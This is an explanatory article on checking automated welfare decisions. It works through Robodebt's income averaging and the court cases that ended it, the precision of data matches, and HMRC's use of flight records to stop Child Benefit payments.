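# Verifying automated determinations in welfare and public benefit decisions

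## What an automated benefit decision is, and what it means to verify one

Governments pay welfare benefits to people who meet legal conditions, such as having a low income, having a child in the household or living in the country. People's circumstances change, so benefit agencies look for incorrect payments by using computers to compare their own files with payroll, tax, bank or travel records held by other bodies. Loosely defined, an automated benefit decision is any decision about a person's entitlement that relies on the output of such a comparison. Sometimes an official investigates the case first. In other cases, software, or an official following it, treats the output as true, and the agency stops a payment or claims money back.

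Much of the evidence on how this goes wrong comes from four programmes. Australia's benefit agency ran Robodebt from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019 and calculated some debts from averaged tax-office income data, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS checked unemployment claims against employers' records and made fraud decisions from October 2013 to early August 2015, according to the Associated Press (2017) for the dates. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit. It had picked some of them for checks using a statistical risk score based on application data, including nationality. In 2024 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using air passengers' travel data to look for Child Benefit claimants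 who had left the country. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined this work in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

### Why agencies depend on claimants

Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, is means-tested, so the award depends on what a household earns and owns. By law, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures income and sets the payment for one month at a time, called an assessment period. Claimants with savings of £16,000 or more cannot get it. For those with less, the amount varies with earnings, rent, children, health and who else lives in the home.

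A residence-tested benefit depends on where the claimant lives. One example is Child Benefit, which HMRC pays to about 6.9 million families. A claimant must broadly be responsible for a child and be "present and ordinarily resident" in the UK. Some people who live overseas can still be entitled, for instance crown servants posted abroad and some people who move to countries that have social security agreements with the UK.

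Agencies do most of their checking when a claim begins. HMRC compares a new Child Benefit claim with data on births, residency and immigration status before paying. The National Audit Office notes that HMRC might then have no further contact with a newborn's family until the child turns 16. Universal Credit claimants have far more changes to report. The Department for Work and Pensions' *What is a change of circumstances?* lists a weekend break abroad, a rent increase and the 21st birthday of anyone in the home. Another official page, *Report a change of circumstances*, tells claimants to report changes as soon as they happen and warns that a change can alter the payment for the whole assessment period, including the days before the report.

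Claimants have this duty mostly for a practical reason, which is that they are the first to know the relevant facts and often the only ones who do. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) accepts that relying on claimants' information makes Universal Credit cheaper to run, but also more complex and at greater risk of fraud and error. Its figures for 2025-26 fit that account. DWP overpaid an estimated 0.2% of spending on the State Pension, which depends mainly on age and contributions, compared with 8.5% on Universal Credit. On Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up for older people, the rate was 10%, and more than half of that came from claimants who stayed abroad longer than the rules permit or under-declared their savings.

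### From record to recovery

When an agency uses a computer to look for overpayments, each case goes through six steps. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented claimant, Dana Hale, who receives an invented allowance of £300 a fortnight. By law, wages count in the fortnight in which she did the work, the first £100 is ignored, and the allowance falls by 50p for every pound above that. Dana has told the agency that she earned nothing between 8 and 21 March.

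| Link | What happens | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record | An organisation enters something in a file for its own purposes | A shop's payroll has £640 for D. Hale, paid on 14 March |
| Match | Software compares two sets of records and finds people in both, or entries that disagree | Payroll £640, declared earnings nil |
| Flag | The agency marks the case as one that may be wrong | "Possible undeclared earnings" appears on a worklist |
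| Finding | An official or a program settles what happened | Dana earned £640 in that fortnight, or she did not |
| Determination | The agency makes a binding decision on entitlement, overpayment or fraud | If she did: entitled to £30, overpaid £270 |
| Recovery | The agency takes the money back | £15 off each payment for 18 fortnights |

The £640 was actually Dana's last pay from a job that ended in February, before she claimed, and the shop paid it late. She was entitled to the full £300.

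The agency writes to Dana that its information shows earnings of £640, and gives her 28 days to send evidence to the contrary. The letter goes to an old address. When the 28 days pass without a reply, an official or a script copies £640 into the earnings field for the fortnight. From then on the output is treated as a fact, although nobody has learned anything more about March since the case was flagged. Every later calculation is done correctly but uses the wrong figure. An official who opens the file in June will see earnings of £640 and have no way to tell that the figure didn't come from a payslip.

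Official procedures differ at this link. The Australian Taxation Office's *What we will do before we amend a return* says a discrepancy "requires verification" and that taxpayers will have at least 28 days to respond before the office acts. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, reports that under Robodebt the agency invited recipients to rebut the inference that they had under-reported their income, and demanded repayment from those who did not. Both procedures include a letter and a chance to reply, but the important difference is what the agency does when it gets no reply.

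An agency can also take adverse action, which means suspending, cutting or refusing a benefit or raising a debt or penalty, before it has found anything. If it suspends payment on the day it opens an enquiry, as HMRC did in its first large round of travel-data checks, the household loses the money because of a flag alone. The *Guidelines on data matching in Australian Government administration* (2014), issued by Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), count even opening an investigation that might lead to a cut as "administrative action". The guidelines are voluntary, though, and generally don't cover matching that uses tax file numbers.

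### Error, fraud and the official's part

Dana's discrepancy turned out not to be an overpayment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) sorts real overpayments into three categories by cause. Official error is a failure, delay or mistaken assessment by the authorities. Claimant error is wrong information or an unreported change where DWP has no evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. For fraud, the claimant must also have been in a position to understand how the matter affected the benefit, and there must be evidence or suspicion of intent.

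A payroll match does not show intent, so it cannot distinguish fraud from error. DWP's fraud figure, £6.8 billion for 2025-26, is an estimate from a checked sample of claims and includes cases where fraud is only suspected. DWP left about £1 billion in overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, out of its headline overpayment figure because it would not reasonably expect those claimants to know that they had a change to report.

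In a fully automated process, software takes a case from flag to determination without a person making any decision about it. MiDAS came close to that, and a Detroit Free Press story in Government Technology describes almost two years of operation "without active human oversight". HMRC, by contrast, told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making in the travel-data checks and that its staff made the decisions to suspend payments.

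An official's involvement does not necessarily verify a decision. If a caseworker reads "payroll £640, declared nil" and clicks to confirm, the agency has no more evidence than it had before. A step without a human is not necessarily a bad one either. DWP takes most employees' wages for Universal Credit straight from payroll reports, and the rules generally base earnings for an assessment period on the reports DWP receives in that period, so the payroll record is very nearly the same thing as the claimant's earnings in law. However, employers report some payments late or in the wrong assessment period. Revenuebenefits' *Universal credit* covers how claimants can have such payments moved and how they can challenge the resulting decisions.

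### What verification has to establish

Verifying a flag means using evidence independent of the flag to establish that the facts the law requires are true of this person in this period. In Dana's case, that means establishing four things.

An official has to settle the legal question before checking any data. The law on Dana's allowance counts wages when she does the work, but the payroll entry gives the date of payment. An official who asks whether she received £640 on 14 March will get a truthful yes and reach a wrongful determination, meaning one that the law or the true facts do not support. The official also has to check the person, because the D. Hale on the payroll may be someone else with a similar name or a mistyped number. The period matters because wages that would cut her allowance in March have no effect on it if she earned them in February. The payroll entry may also be false,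 since the shop may have entered the payment and cancelled it a week later.

Independence is the part of verification that agencies can most easily miss. Neither rerunning the match nor checking a second database that draws on the same payroll return provides independent evidence. A bank statement would confirm that the money arrived, but not which period it covered. A payslip showing the hours worked, or a call to the shop, would establish that. In most cases, Dana's own answer would also be enough if she agreed that she had worked those days and forgotten to declare them. Verification can be quick and simple when the claimant and the record agree.

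An unverified determination can still be correct. If Dana had worked in March, the agency's same careless process would have produced the right sum. A count of wrongful determinations is therefore a limited measure of how well an agency checks, and an agency can fail to notice for some time that it has stopped checking.

### How often a flag is right

Precision and the false-flag rate both describe the quality of a match and are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of flagged cases that investigation shows to be wrong. The false-flag rate is the share of correctly paid claimants whom the match flags.

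Suppose an agency pays 100,000 people and overpays 5,000 of them. Its match flags 4,000 of those 5,000, and also 1,900 of the 95,000 who were paid correctly. The false-flag rate is only 2%, but precision is 4,000 out of 5,900, or about 68%, so nearly one flagged person in three was paid correctly. With the same error rates, precision falls as overpayments become rarer. If the agency overpaid only 1,000 people, the match would flag 800 of them and 1,980 of the other 99,000, and precision would be about 29%.

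Precision is the most useful figure for an official reviewing a flagged file. Someone who hears "2% false flags" may conclude that the file has a 98% chance of being wrong, when the true chance in the second example is under a third. The reported precision also depends on honest investigation. An agency that treats every unanswered letter as a confirmed overpayment will report high precision and count Dana's case as a correct flag.

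### The case for matching

Data matching can still be useful. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26, or 3.2% of benefit spending, and recovered about £1.2 billion. HMRC has consistently found that most fraud and error in Child Benefit arises because claimants have not told it about a change in their circumstances. Late discovery hurts claimants too, because the debt grows and DWP may ask for the money back even when it overpaid by mistake. If the change is real, catching it in the second month instead of the twentieth leaves the claimant with a smaller debt.

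Matching can also save people from filling in forms. An employee on Universal Credit who gets a pay rise doesn't have to report it, because payroll data go directly to DWP. HMRC compared its travel-data checks with periodically asking every Child Benefit family to reconfirm its eligibility, and expected the checks to flag fewer than 1% of eligible recipients. One per cent of 6.9 million families is 69,000, so the trade-off is worthwhile only if the agency asks little of the people it flags by mistake.

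Sometimes the department already holds the data it needs. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take account of income from other benefits. It blames the claimant in some of these cases, although its own records show which other benefits that person receives. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018-19 and regards these cases as official error. It thinks DWP could reduce them significantly by integrating its data better.

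The gains are limited because matching can only find what another body has recorded. Undeclared earnings, partners and savings account for more than 60% of the money that DWP attributes to Universal Credit fraud. Banks have records of savings, but cash from self-employment and a partner who has moved in often leave no record that an agency could compare.

Decisions that don't involve matching also go wrong. Official error led DWP to overpay £1.1 billion and underpay £1.2 billion in 2025-26. Those totals combine human slips with delays and other failures. Disability Living Allowance is a clearer example because its awards depend on a judgement about a person's needs. DWP's own wrong awards underpaid claimants by an amount equal to 2.3% of all spending on that benefit.

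Australia's benefit agency had matched its files with tax records and recovered overpayments long before Robodebt. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, Robodebt shifted most of the work of checking the tax office's lump-sum income figures against fortnightly payments from the agency to recipients.

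## Checking that the data answer the legal question: income averaging in Robodebt

The first check on a data match is whether the data, if accurate, could answer the legal question. An official can do this before opening any case by writing down the fact the law requires and comparing it with what the record contains. Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, that fact was a person's income in a particular fortnight. The tax office instead held a total for each job over a period the employer had entered. Employers could enter the whole financial year, 1 July to 30 June, even for someone who had worked only three months of it.

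The fortnightly rule was meant to support casual and part-time workers in the fortnights when they had little income, even if they earned well in others. Recipients also had to report their income every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefit service, so Centrelink already had a figure for the right period. The reported figure might have been false, which is a good reason to compare it with tax data, but a yearly total could not replace it.

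### Mismatches before Robodebt

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, used to treat a mismatch with tax data only as a reason to look at a file. The Robodebt Royal Commission describes this older practice in its overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year compliance officers picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more specific payment details, and only then might DHS raise a debt.

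Even then, officers sometimes averaged income, but in limited circumstances and often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. Averaging does no harm in those cases because the recipient's agreement provides the evidence missing from the yearly total.

Robodebt kept the data match but dropped most of the enquiry. DHS now treated employers' figures as its main source on a person's income, and could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed those figures. DHS wanted most cases handled online with as little staff time as possible, because the savings depended on it. The scheme also went back about five years. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with forecast gross savings of $1.1 billion. That was roughly 289,000 possible overpayments a year, compared with 20,000 a year before.

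The Royal Commission thought the forecast rested on the mistaken assumption that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant a correspondingly large sum in unpaid debts. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files, about 20,000 for each of those years, and had probably found most of the money owed.

### From match to debt notice

Robodebt ran under several names. Services Australia, formerly DHS, lists a manual version, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. DHS released the online version to a limited group in July 2016 and to everyone that September. The details varied, but every version used averaged tax data to raise debts.

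The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a test case, describes the 2017-18 version. DHS obtained a person's wage data for a past financial year and added up the year's pay from every employer the person had worked for while on benefit. It multiplied the total by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit, so three months on benefit gave a multiplier of 25%. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported.

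The multiplication already assumes steady earnings. Suppose someone worked from July to December, claimed from January to June, and truthfully reported no wages while claiming. If the employer had entered the full year as the employment period, this test would assign half the year's wages to the claim period and flag the person. So the assumption affected whom DHS suspected as well as how much it later demanded.

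DHS then wrote to the person's last known address to explain that the tax office's information differed from what the person had told Centrelink. It gave the dates and earnings and warned that it might apply them to the person's record.

In the online version, recipients had to log on and confirm or correct the figures. Some confirmed them because the employer's name was right and the amount was what they had earned that year. DHS did not warn them that it would then spread the amount across the employer's period, often the entire year, and raise a debt from the result. The system treated a truthful answer about the year's income as if it were about each fortnight's.

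If nobody replied, or the reply did not explain the difference, DHS averaged the income. From 2017, a compliance officer handled this stage after 28 days without a reply. The officer divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period, calculated the benefit due on those figures, and continued if the result was a debt of more than $50. The instructions then required the officer to search Centrelink's files for an explanation and try twice to telephone the person. The officer could use income that Centrelink had already verified, but could use the person's own fortnightly reports only if a conversation with the person verified them. If the calls failed, the officer was to treat the averaged calculation as accurate enough to conclude that the person owed a debt.

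DHS then sent a debt notice, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the money from current benefit payments, take it from a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

Many cases ended in averaging. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, and from September 2016 DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online version. According to Justice Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of about $4,070 each. It collected roughly $751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

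### What averaging does to a means test

The flaw is easiest to see in a simplified means test. Let Y be someone's wages for a full financial year. Averaging deems the person to have earned Y/26 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. (If the employer gave a shorter period, the total is divided by the number of fortnights in that period instead.) For an income of y in a fortnight, the benefit is

B(y) = max(0, M − t × max(0, y − f))

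where M is the maximum payment, f is the income a person can have before the payment starts to fall, and t is the cut for each dollar above f. The examples below use illustrative values: M = $500, f = $100 and t = 0.5. The payment is then $500 for anyone earning up to $100, and it reaches zero at an income of $1,100.

For example, a person might earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefit for the other 13, with no wages. The correct payment is $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in total. The year's wages are $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefit. At $1,000, the formula gives $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, a total debt of $5,850, although the claimant reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

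Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Another person is on benefit all year, earns $200 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the others, and reports all of it. The payment should fall by $50 in each fortnight with wages, or $650 over the year. The average is $100 a fortnight, which is the income-free amount under the test, so averaging produces no reduction. If this person had hidden the wages, the method would have missed an overpayment of $650.

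| Claimant | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit after averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 in 13 fortnights off benefit, then 13 on benefit without wages | $6,500 | $650 | Invents a debt of $5,850 |
| On benefit all year, $200 in 13 fortnights | $12,350 | $13,000 | Misses a reduction of $650 |
| On benefit all year, $2,200 in 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $0 | Invents a debt of $6,500 |

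The last row shows that averaging can produce a false debt even when the claimant doesn't move on or off benefit. This claimant correctly receives nothing in the fortnights with high pay and $500 in the others. Their average income is $1,100 a fortnight, and at that income the payment would be zero all year.

Averaging gives the right answer if income was constant. It also gives the right total if the person was on benefit for the whole period and earned between $100 and $1,100 every fortnight, because each extra dollar then cuts the payment by 50 cents whichever fortnight it falls in. An official cannot tell from an annual figure whether either condition holds.

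The size and even the direction of the error from averaging depend on the pattern of earnings within the year, which the data don't show, so a simple downward correction would not fix it. Robodebt's errors did tend to go against recipients, because DHS looked for cases in which averaged income exceeded reported income and had no similar search for people it had underpaid.

A yearly total can still prove that a person misreported their income. If someone was on benefit all year and reported no wages, but the tax data correctly show $26,000, some of the reports must be false. The overpayment could be as little as $500, if all the money came in one fortnight, or as much as $11,800, if it was spread in the way that reduces the benefit most. The total therefore justifies a serious enquiry but does little to establish the size of the debt.

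Michigan's MiDAS made a similar mistake by spreading quarterly wages over weeks.

### How few recipients had stable incomes

Averaging might have been a tolerable shortcut if most recipients had earned about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, examined whether they did in *Report to the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The report gives his own views, not the Commission's. He used Department of Social Services records on people who received any of five payments between 2010-11 and 2018-19. Those payments covered around 91% of the people whose discrepancies Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

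He gave the main figures in an article for The Conversation. Among people who had income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5% for Newstart (the main unemployment payment) and Austudy (a payment for older students), and between 5% and 10% for Parenting Payment. Of the people with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight away from their own average, and more than 80% had variations above $200.

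Many recipients were also on benefit for only part of the year, like the first claimant in the table. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015-16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point during the year. Students are especially likely to be in this position because the Australian academic year starts in the middle of the tax year. A person who works until January and then enrols will have wages and benefit in the same tax year but in different months.

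These figures cannot be used to work out how many averaged debts were wrong. Only 20% to 40% of people on Newstart and Youth Allowance had earnings while receiving them, and the people Robodebt selected were not a random sample of that group. Some of those selected had certainly under-reported their earnings. But Whiteford's analysis does show that steady earnings were not a reasonable default assumption for people about whom DHS knew nothing else.

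DHS could have found this out in advance from the government's own records. Whiteford also cites published statistics from 2014 showing that pay varied between pay periods for about 53% of casual workers. Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, so the government was averaging irregular incomes that its own policy had encouraged. Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

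### The advice that the scheme needed legislation

Government lawyers and policy staff raised the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 DHS consulted the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for social security policy, about the idea. DSS's in-house lawyers stressed that the Act required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff separately advised that averaging was not consistent with the legislation and that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. The legal journal LSJ dates the legal advice to November 2014 and reports that a DHS brief to the human services minister in January 2015 identified a potential need to change the law.

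In February 2015 DHS put the proposal to ministers and passed on DSS's view that it would need legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed the document on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. Less than two weeks later, officials had written in a draft Cabinet proposal that no legislation was required. They did not mention averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which later investigated some of the people involved, a Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March as one of 51 social services proposals.

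The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped from the plan, because the number of reviews had not changed and the expected savings had barely changed. It also pointed out that a lawful version would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the rule under which Centrelink had paid people years earlier, and that such a bill would have met strong opposition.

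The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that every new policy proposal be required to state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and that departments be required to attach any legal advice on the point. This would bring the first check forward to when ministers decide on a scheme. By 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

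### Deanna Amato's debt

The case that ended averaging concerned a student, Deanna Amato. She worked for a café company in Melbourne during the 2011-12 financial year and began a full-time course in February 2012. She later told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first half of the year and then cut back to study. Centrelink paid her $2,882.20 in Austudy from early April to late June, based on the income she reported for each fortnight.

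More than five years later, DHS obtained the tax data, which recorded her café earnings as $24,811 for 1 July 2011 to 30 June 2012. DHS wrote to an address she had left in 2014. She had not told Centrelink about the move and did not have to, because she was no longer on benefit. The post office reported the first letter as delivered, but a second came back.

In February 2018 a compliance officer left her two telephone messages on consecutive days. Within an hour of the second message, an officer decided to spread the $24,811 evenly over the year. The resulting figure of about $949 a fortnight replaced the amounts she had reported. On 2 March DHS demanded $2,924.28 plus a penalty of $291.10. Even without the penalty, the debt was $42 more than all the Austudy she had received, because the calculation included a fortnight for which Centrelink had not paid her.

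Amato found out about the debt in January 2019, after DHS had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. When she complained, staff carried out a quality check. They removed the extra fortnight, which reduced the total to $2,754.82, but still relied on averaging the same tax figure. The department used its powers to get information from her employer and her bank only after she went to court. In August 2019 it concluded from those records that she had no debt.

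Her lawyers set out the legal argument in Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019). Under the Act, a payment became a debt "if, and only if" one of its provisions expressly made it one. The relevant provision applied where the person had not been entitled to the payment. Entitlement depended on income in the fortnight, so an official needed some rational basis for a finding about that fortnight, and a yearly total covered the wrong period. The Act gave the department ample powers to obtain better evidence, and it specified when Parliament wanted officials to spread income over longer periods. The lawyers also raised the burden of proof, objecting that the method made recipients disprove a debt.

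Their strongest claim was that data about one period cannot be probative of income in another. This is too strong as a general rule, because a yearly total can expose false reports by someone who received benefits all year. But it was correct for Amato, who had earned an unknown part of the $24,811 before she claimed any benefit.

The government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the central finding that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support equal earnings across the fortnights. The conclusion that Amato owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to the orders quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. The penalty and the seizure of the tax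 refund were also unlawful because both depended on the debt.

The judge did not have to choose between competing arguments because these were consent orders about one person's debt. The government had already changed its approach by then. Pro Bono Australia reports that Centrelink told staff in an internal email of 19 November that debts would in future have to be based on actual earnings in the relevant fortnights.

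### The wider ruling in Prygodicz

Katherine Prygodicz and five other recipients brought a class action on behalf of about 648,000 people. The parties settled on the first day of the trial, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. His judgment includes a declaration, again made with the government's consent, that applies the reasoning in Amato to the whole class.

Under the declaration, a debt decision is invalid if it meets four conditions. First, the person's benefit rate depended on their fortnightly income. Second, the government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported. Third, it based that assumption solely on tax office data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate and no other supporting evidence. Fourth, it reached the fortnightly figure by averaging the data over a longer period.

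The declaration does not ban all averaging. An official who had a contract showing a fixed salary could still divide the yearly total by 26, because the contract would be evidence of a constant rate. The declaration also does not affect debts that officials calculated from payslips and bank statements. About 202,000 class members were excluded from the financial settlement because their debts were based largely on such records. Their lawyers argued that the debts were tainted because people had handed over the records in response to an unlawful process. Murphy thought this argument would probably have failed at trial.

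He wrote scathingly that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many recipients have casual or intermittent work, and that an average is unlikely to match what a recipient earns in a given fortnight. He found little to indicate that these ministers and officials actually knew the system was unlawful, but he was writing two years before the Royal Commission reported, and the class action never reached a full trial.

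### The government's defences

The data matching predated Robodebt, but Robodebt let DHS raise a debt on a mismatch alone. Ministers nevertheless insisted in 2017 that the system had not changed.

A more serious defence of averaging was that it was a last resort. In early 2017 a DSS lawyer advised, without citing legislation or case law, that DHS could act on averaged income if a person had been given an opportunity to provide information and had not taken it. If silence always ended the matter, a person who had hidden earnings could avoid a debt by ignoring the letter. However, silence provides no information about what someone earned in a given fortnight, and people can be silent for other reasons, as Amato was because she had moved.

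Averaging was not the last resort either, because DHS could require employers to provide information and had routinely done so before 2015. If an employer has closed and the bank records are gone, the department's only evidence of fortnightly income is the person's own reports, and dividing a yearly total by 26 does not add evidence of what the person earned in any particular fortnight.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's April 2017 conclusion that the scheme was operating consistently with the law deserves little weight as support for the government's position. According to the Royal Commission, DSS first gave the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, only the favourable 2017 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, officials said DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because that opportunity had been part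 of the plan from the start. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

In the class action, the government admitted that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But it argued that four of the applicants, and an unspecified number of others, had in fact been overpaid, and that this gave it a "juristic reason" to keep the money it had collected from them. The applicants replied that Australian law recognises no such defence. The case settled, so no court decided the point, although Murphy thought that people who had repaid averaged debts had good prospects of recovering their money.

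The government may well have been right that some of these people owed money, since income averaging can sometimes identify a real debtor without using the person's actual income for the relevant fortnight. But to show which people owed money, the government would have needed the payslips, bank statements or employers' records that DHS had chosen not to collect.

### Spreading a payslip over days

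Income apportionment, in the sense used here, is a narrower practice that is easy to confuse with averaging. The official starts from a payslip, but its dates don't line up with a benefit fortnight, so the official spreads the pay evenly over the days it covers and assigns each day's share to the fortnight in which it falls. (The documents in the Amato case also use "apportioned" for Robodebt's spreading of tax data, which adds to the confusion.)

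Suppose a payslip shows $700 for 14 days, and a new benefit fortnight begins halfway through. Apportionment assigns $350 to each fortnight. If the person did all the work in the first week, they actually earned $700 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Under the illustrative means test above, and with no other wages, the correct payments are $200 and $500, a total of $700. Apportionment gives $375 twice, or $750, which is $50 too much. If the person only began claiming in the second fortnight, apportionment cuts their first payment by $125 because of wages earned before the claim.

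Apportioning a payslip's income evenly across the days it covers causes much smaller errors than Robodebt's averaging, because it can misplace income only within those days, whereas averaging a yearly total can move income by months. The payslip is also good evidence that the person worked at about that time. Even so, the official is assuming an even pattern of work without evidence of one. Where the law counts income on the day that someone earns it, this raises the same question as Robodebt about whether the document can show when the person earned the income. The declaration in Prygodicz does not settle whether apportionment is lawful, since it covers only debts that relied solely on tax office data.

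An official who needs the exact split can ask for a roster or timesheet. Legislators can also avoid the problem for future payments by counting income when the employer pays it, as the Universal Credit rules broadly do for employees. Officials can then tell directly from the date on the payslip when the income counts, although someone paid late may lose benefit in a period when they did no work.

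## Checking the records and measuring how often a match is right: Child Benefit and travel data

Data can be relevant to the legal question and still be wrong about the claimant. Child Benefit stops after eight weeks living outside the UK, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, so the dates someone left and returned matter. But HMRC's travel data included some departures that never took place and lacked some returns.

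Before using a source, an official can look for such faults by finding out which events create an entry and which do not, how old the entries are, and how anyone knows that an entry belongs to a particular claimant.

### What a travel record shows

Airlines must send the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, details of their passengers before an international flight. HMRC relied mainly on these details, called Advance Passenger Information. They include people who missed the flight or changed their plans, so an entry shows only that someone was due to travel. Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. Two years later, HMRC wrote that it was stopping her Child Benefit and that it had information that she had left the country, according to *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* in The Detail, a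 Belfast news site that investigated the scheme with the Guardian.

The Home Office had no easy way to check whether a passenger had boarded. According to the National Audit Office, the UK does not currently collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing do not hold such data on people arriving. The Home Office instead looked for claimants whose passenger records suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks.

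A single missing entry could therefore make a holiday look like emigration. HMRC's pilot and first rollout used only flight data, so claimants who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear still abroad. People in Northern Ireland had the same problem if they flew home through Dublin, because there are no passport checks at the land border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy and returned through Dublin. HMRC's letter gave the date she left and added, "we have no record of your return". The article describes another claimant, Simon Pilbrow, who flew both ways through Heathrow on a five-day holiday in 2023 and still lost his payments, so the missing routes do not explain every error.

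Old entries are also harder to dispute, because a claimant may no longer have tickets from two years ago. They may not reflect current entitlement either, since someone who spent four months abroad in 2023 may be fully entitled today. Checking more years also covers more trips, which increases the chance of an error. If the data are missing one leg of 0.5% of round trips, a claimant who takes two trips a year has about a 1% chance of a false absence in one year and about a 5% chance over five years.

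Later travel records can sometimes reveal the mistake. HMRC told Jessica Paine, a self-employed lecturer, that she had left the UK in March 2024, but she had postponed that work trip. She had been in and out of the country three times in 2025, but when she rang, HMRC said it did not have that information. A later departure from the UK is evidence that the person had come back, but an official would still need to look further, because an emigrant who visits relatives would produce the same pattern.

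### Whether the record belongs to the claimant

HMRC gave the Home Office each claimant's full name, date of birth, National Insurance number and home address, and the Home Office searched its travel data for the same people. Statisticians call this record linkage. Exact linkage treats two records as the same person only if the chosen fields agree completely. This works well when both files share a unique number, but airlines do not ask passengers for a National Insurance number. Names and dates of birth identify people less reliably than most of us would guess.

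Suppose 3,000 women in the UK are called Sarah Jones, and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 40 years, or about 14,600 days. They form about 4.5 million pairs, and one pair in 14,600 will share a date of birth by chance, which gives about 308 pairs. If one woman in such a pair emigrates and the other claims Child Benefit, matching records exactly on name and date of birth can attach the emigrant's flight to the claimant. It can also miss a claimant who did emigrate but whose name is spelled "Sara" on her booking.

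In probabilistic linkage, the analyst estimates for each field how likely the observed agreement or disagreement would be if the records belonged to the same person, and divides this by how likely it would be if they belonged to different people. Agreement on a rare surname therefore counts for much more than agreement on Jones. Multiplying the ratios for all the fields gives the overall strength of the evidence, provided the fields are roughly independent.

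For example, a passenger record might have the same name and date of birth as a claimant called Sarah Jones but a different address. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Field | Result | If the same person | If different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Agrees | 95% | 1 in 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Date of birth | Agrees | 98% | 1 in 14,600 | about 14,300 |
| Address | Differs | 20% | almost 100% | 0.2 |

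The product is about 13.6 million. If the passenger could have been any of 15 million women, the odds that she was the claimant were 1 to 15 million before looking at the fields, so the final probability is only about 48%.

The analyst then chooses the minimum probability for accepting a link. A lower cut-off finds more of the people who have left, but attaches more flights to the wrong claimants. The National Audit Office lists incorrect or misattributed travel records among the faults in HMRC's first rollout, but does not say how many there were.

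### The 2024 pilot

HMRC had no reliable way of finding claimants who moved abroad without telling it. It originally estimated the annual loss at between £10 million and £30 million, and called this conservative. In 2021 it began discussing travel data with the Home Office, and by 2023 the two departments had chosen the Digital Economy Act as the legal basis for sharing the data. The Act requires a pilot first. The Home Office advised that travel data could not determine residency on its own and was only a starting point for enquiries.

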